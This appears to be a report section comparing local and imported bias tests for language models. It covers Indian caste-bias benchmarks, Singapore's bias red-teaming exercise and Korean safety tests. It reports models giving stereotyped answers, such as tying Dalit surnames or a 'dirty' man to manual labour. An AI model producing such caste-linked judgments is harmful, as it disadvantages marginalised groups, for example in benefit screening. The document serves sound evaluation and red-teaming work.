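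BharatBBQ has 323 question templates. Tomar and colleagues kept 164 from BBQ unchanged, adapted 20 (replacing an American supermarket with an Indian chain, for example) and wrote 139 new ones, including 25 on caste and 41 on Indian regions. They filled the templates with different groups to produce 49,108 questions, then translated these into seven Indian languages, bringing the total to 392,864.

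BharatBBQ tested five families of fairly small models. The models were generally less accurate in Indian languages than in English, and usually more biased on BharatBBQ's English questions than on BBQ's. All five did badly on disability, which both tests cover.

A successor, *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), tests for caste bias without mentioning caste. It replaces group labels with cues, such as wearing the sacred thread associated with Brahmins. Ten annotators in India checked whether people connect the caste cues with caste. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no lean either way and 1 means the model always chooses the stereotyped answer.

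Eight open models had an average bias score of 0.05 when a question named the group but gave too little information to answer. When the question gave only cues to the group instead of naming it, the average rose to 0.31. The score was 0.60 for caste, compared with 0.43 for socio-economic status and 0.30 for age, and was lowest for gender. Showing the models five examples with correct answers reduced the overall average to 0.06, but the caste score only to 0.23.

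Commercial models did better, with Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring 0.23 on caste cues and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scoring 0.15. But Vedula and colleagues gave these models only 600 questions, about 100 for each trait. They also chose the makers' smaller models, so the strongest ones might score differently.

Caste also affects longer answers. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (July 2026) reported that chatbots linked a Dalit surname with community service and overcoming barriers, and an upper-caste surname with technology, venture capital and elite recognition. Claude and Grok showed similar but weaker patterns.

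*Sima AIunty* (2026) audited five families of models that judged possible marriage partners from the viewpoint of someone of a stated caste and a traditional family, so the results may partly reflect role-play. Caste still affected the judgments when the instructions said to ignore it, although Llama's preference for same-caste matches shrank. BharatGPT, an Indian model, was among those with a caste-linked pattern.

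Other Indian tests broadly agree, with exceptions. *FairI Tales* (2025) used 20,000 scenario templates on 14 models and found strong negative bias against marginalised groups. Zaveri and Shah (*Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, 2025) ran five studies covering occupations across all of India's districts and found bias in how models represent marginalised people. In *IndiBias* (2024), almost all models associated upper castes with more pleasant words in both Hindi and English, but mBART leaned towards lower castes in both.

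These findings matter most for the benefit screener, if its maker builds it on a language model. The model could infer an applicant's caste from their surname, job and village even if the form has no caste field, and telling it to ignore caste might not be enough. But a biased answer to a test question is only indirect evidence that the screener would refuse Dalits more often. To find out, its maker would have to submit applications that differed only in these details and compare the scores.

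### Singapore's red-teaming exercise

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held a red teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries including India, tested four language models in English and in their own languages. They had to write prompts as ordinary users would and flag any biased answer. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers the experts flagged. In an online follow-up, 308 people flagged another 3,104 answers, of which annotators accepted 1,887.

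The organisers gave participants a list of BBQ's categories, with geography added and physical appearance left out. Indian participants asked to add caste and ranked it as their top concern, ahead of religion and gender. Korean participants asked to add physical appearance. Vietnamese participants reported prejudice against young people, because older people get more respect in Vietnam.

| Category | Accepted problems in November | Share | In BBQ? |
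|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 348 | 26.1% | Yes |
| Race, religion and ethnicity | 305 | 22.8% | Yes |
| Geography and national identity | 302 | 22.6% | Nationality only |
| Socio-economic status | 253 | 19.0% | Yes |
| Unique to a country | 127 | 9.5% | Mostly not |

At least 906 of the 1,335 problems (68%) were in categories that BBQ already had. The "unique" category, which included caste, had the fewest problems, and its total combines caste with other biases. Geography was probably a more useful addition, since five of the nine countries ranked it among their top three concerns.

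The shares partly reflect the scoring rules, which encouraged participants to spread their effort by giving bonus points for finding problems in at least four of the five categories. The exercise also can't show how often the models gave biased answers, because annotators saw only the answers that participants had flagged. Some prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, and IMDA suspects it may have picked the one mentioned first.

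Singapore repeated the exercise with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. This time, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), they looked for data leaks from AI apps instead of bias. So the new edition can't show whether models have become less biased since 2024.

### Korea's AssurAI

*AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a Korean list of 35 AI risks and 11,480 test items in text, images, video and audio. The list adds no new hazard, as Lim and colleagues adapted 30 of the risks from AIR 2024 and the other five from the MIT AI Risk Repository. They chose risks that were widely recognised, relevant to Korea and practical to write test items for, and did not aim for a complete list.

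The items are the local contribution. Experts wrote roughly a tenth of them with Korean society in mind, and crowd workers followed those examples to write the rest. Three people independently labelled every item, and specialists reviewed the results.

AssurAI reports safety scores rather than a count of problems found. A language model rated each answer from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe), and four open models averaged between 3.30 and 3.90 on the text items. Llama 3.1 scored lowest, and EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model, was not significantly safer than Qwen or Mistral. Lim and colleagues did not run an English test on the same models, so their scores can't show whether the Korean items found more problems than English ones would.

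### The argument for local frameworks

The claim that local frameworks catch more hazards depends on five premises:

1. Some serious hazards matter mainly in certain countries or regions.
2. Imported lists omit these hazards or describe them too vaguely for testers to look for them.
3. People who know the country can name the hazards and write tests that detect them.
4. The same effort spent on an imported test would not find as much.
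5. Local frameworks do not leave out more than they add.

Caste bias supports the premise that some hazards are regional, but national borders are a poor guide to where they matter. IMDA calls caste bias unique to India, but *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes caste in its tests for stereotypes in Nepal. A shared South Asian test might be more useful than separate national ones.

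The evidence for the other premises is more mixed, partly because a local framework can change the hazard list, the questions, the language or the people who write the test. Any of these changes could explain why it finds more hazards.

### Whether "discrimination" already covers caste

In one sense, an open category covers caste completely, because all caste discrimination is discrimination. AIR 2024 even names caste.

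A tester who knows little about India might turn the category "discrimination" into a test that compares results by race and sex, find no difference and mark the category as checked. BBQ is also meant to be broad, but it can't detect caste bias because none of its questions contrasts two castes. Adding "caste" to the list would at least prompt the tester to look for caste bias.

Singapore's open category worked because Indian experts took part and identified caste before the testing started. If IMDA had kept the open category but invited only American testers, caste might well not have come up.

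Even people who know a hazard may record it under another name. In one Hindi prompt from a Singapore exercise, a user described a man called Samar as very dirty and asked for six jobs he might have. The model's suggestions included sewer cleaner and carcass disposal worker. The exercise recorded this as socio-economic bias because it linked dirt with manual labour. Tradition assigned both jobs to Dalits, so the response could also count as caste bias, which an auditor who counted only entries labelled "caste" would miss.

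### Whether the questions make the difference

A category on both lists can still need local questions. BBQ covers age, for instance, but an American question about whether an old person is forgetful would not detect the Vietnamese prejudice against the young. Likewise, a model can discriminate against a Dalit surname on the basis of caste only if it has learned to associate the two, and a tester needs to know the same association to catch the bias.

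The comparison of BharatBBQ with BBQ is weaker evidence for local questions than it seems. Llama's bias score on disability rose from 0.11 on BBQ to 0.33 on BharatBBQ, but 21 of the 25 disability templates came from BBQ unchanged. Tomar and colleagues also added more groups to compare, more ways of saying "unknown" and a fuller set of positive and negative questions. Those changes might explain much of the increase, and an American team could have made them.

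In the same comparison, the Indian model Sarvam showed almost no bias on BBQ when information was missing, but did show bias on BharatBBQ. Tomar and colleagues suspect that Sarvam was trained on BBQ. This is a reason to use a new test but not necessarily a local one, because a newly written American test might have caught some of the same bias.

*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), a Korean test of models that handle both images and text, raises similar doubts. English prompts produced harmful answers 29.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for Korean prompts with local cultural details. Much of that gap may come from language, because in a separate comparison on one model, cultural details raised the rate only from 37.4% to 40.1%.

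Kim and colleagues found that only 8–10% of the original English questions contained anything cultural to adapt, so they also wrote questions about Korean history and society. Nine of their 12 models gave harmful answers less often to these than to the adapted English ones. They caution against attributing this to culture, because the two sets differ in their topics, images and wording. A language model graded the answers and agreed with people on 81% of a sample of 300.

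Even so, local questions can catch errors that translated ones, such as a question about bomb-making, would not reveal. One model linked the May 18 Democratic Uprising, a 1980 protest against military rule in the South Korean city of Gwangju, to North Korea without any historical basis.

### Whether language makes the difference

In Singapore, annotators accepted 67% of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but Hindi and Mandarin were exceptions. Participants' skill in each language may also explain part of the gap, and different annotators judged the English and regional answers.

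Models can show caste bias in English as well as in Indian languages. Khandelwal and colleagues wrote their sentences in English so that language would not affect the comparison with American stereotypes. The models tested in *IndiBias* mostly favoured upper castes in both English and Hindi. A foreign company that tested its chatbot only in English could therefore find caste bias, provided its tests covered caste.

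Testing in Indian languages also matters because a model that understands Tamil or Odia poorly may give wrong answers that look like bias, and because some prejudices depend on local expressions. Tomar and colleagues found that bias did not always increase outside English. When a question gave too little information, some models relied heavily on stereotypes in English, perhaps because their training data contained more biased English text.

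### The same effort on an imported test

None of these studies compared an imported test with a local test on the same budget. *ImplicitBBQ* comes closest because it uses one method for all its traits. Its caste questions revealed more bias on average than its questions about gender, religion or age. That suggests adding caste questions would reveal more bias than adding the same number of gender questions, at least for the open models.

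A local test can still find fewer problems overall. As an invented example, suppose a team can ask at most 1,200 questions, and a model gives biased answers to 20% of disability questions and 5% of gender questions.

| Share of caste questions with biased answers | Problems found by an imported test (600 disability, 600 gender) | Problems found by a local test (400 each on disability, gender and caste) |
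|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 220 |
| 10% | 150 | 140 |

At 10%, the local test finds ten fewer problems in total than the imported test, but 40 of the problems it finds concern caste, and the imported test would find none of those however many questions the team added. The total count is therefore a poor way to choose between them. Finding those 40 is probably worth missing 50 others for a benefit screener in India, but the answer depends on what the product does.

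Some of the worst results were in categories that imported lists already cover. *IndiCASA* (G S, S and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on 2,575 sentences about caste, gender, religion, disability and socio-economic status, and found bias about disability notably persistent. An Indian company that tested for caste but not disability could miss some of its product's most serious biases.

Imported and local tests also overlap more than the argument suggests. BharatBBQ puts Indian content in an American format, and only 25 of its templates (8%) cover caste. *ImplicitBBQ* then reused those 25 in a new design. An American team could cover caste by adding the same templates to its own test, without building a new framework, although it would need Indian experts to write or check them.

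### What local tests leave out

BharatBBQ omits race because Tomar and colleagues judged that racial divisions in India differ from those in the United States. They treat caste and region as partly overlapping with race, and their questions do include prejudice against people from north-eastern India. But the test would miss bias against Black people living in India, and it also drops stereotypes about Jewish people. These are reasonable choices for a test of common Indian prejudices, but a company that replaced BBQ with BharatBBQ would no longer be testing for those biases.

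AssurAI leaves out hazards that matter for health products. AIR 2024, one of its sources, has a group for advice in heavily regulated industries, which applies to the symptom chatbot, and a group for automated decision-making, which applies to the benefit screener. Neither is among the 35 Korean risks. AssurAI does cover overreliance on AI, but a developer that used AssurAI as a complete safety check could launch the chatbot in Korea without testing its medical advice.

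Local lists can also oversimplify their own country. Khandelwal and colleagues compared only Brahmins and Dalits, and used "Dalit" as an umbrella term for all the lower castes. India has thousands of castes, and a model might treat two groups near the middle very differently without affecting the score. Tomar and colleagues collected stereotypes partly through an online form, which people without internet access could not fill in. They then kept only stereotypes they could support with news or research articles. Both steps make the list more reliable but favour prejudices that people already write about.

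None of these tests covers Brazil. A Brazilian bias test would probably need its own racial categories, since the national census counts "pardo" (mixed-race) people separately from Black and white people. It would also need to cover regional prejudice, such as stereotypes about people from the north-east. A Brazilian hospital using an American bias test that covers only Black and white patients would not learn how a system treats mixed-race patients.

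Finding a bias also does not oblige anyone to fix it. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, India has no binding requirement for caste-specific bias audits. CDSCO's reviewers could raise caste when they assess the symptom chatbot's evidence on bias. The benefit screener needs no licence, though, so its maker could skip every test described here and still sell it to a state government.
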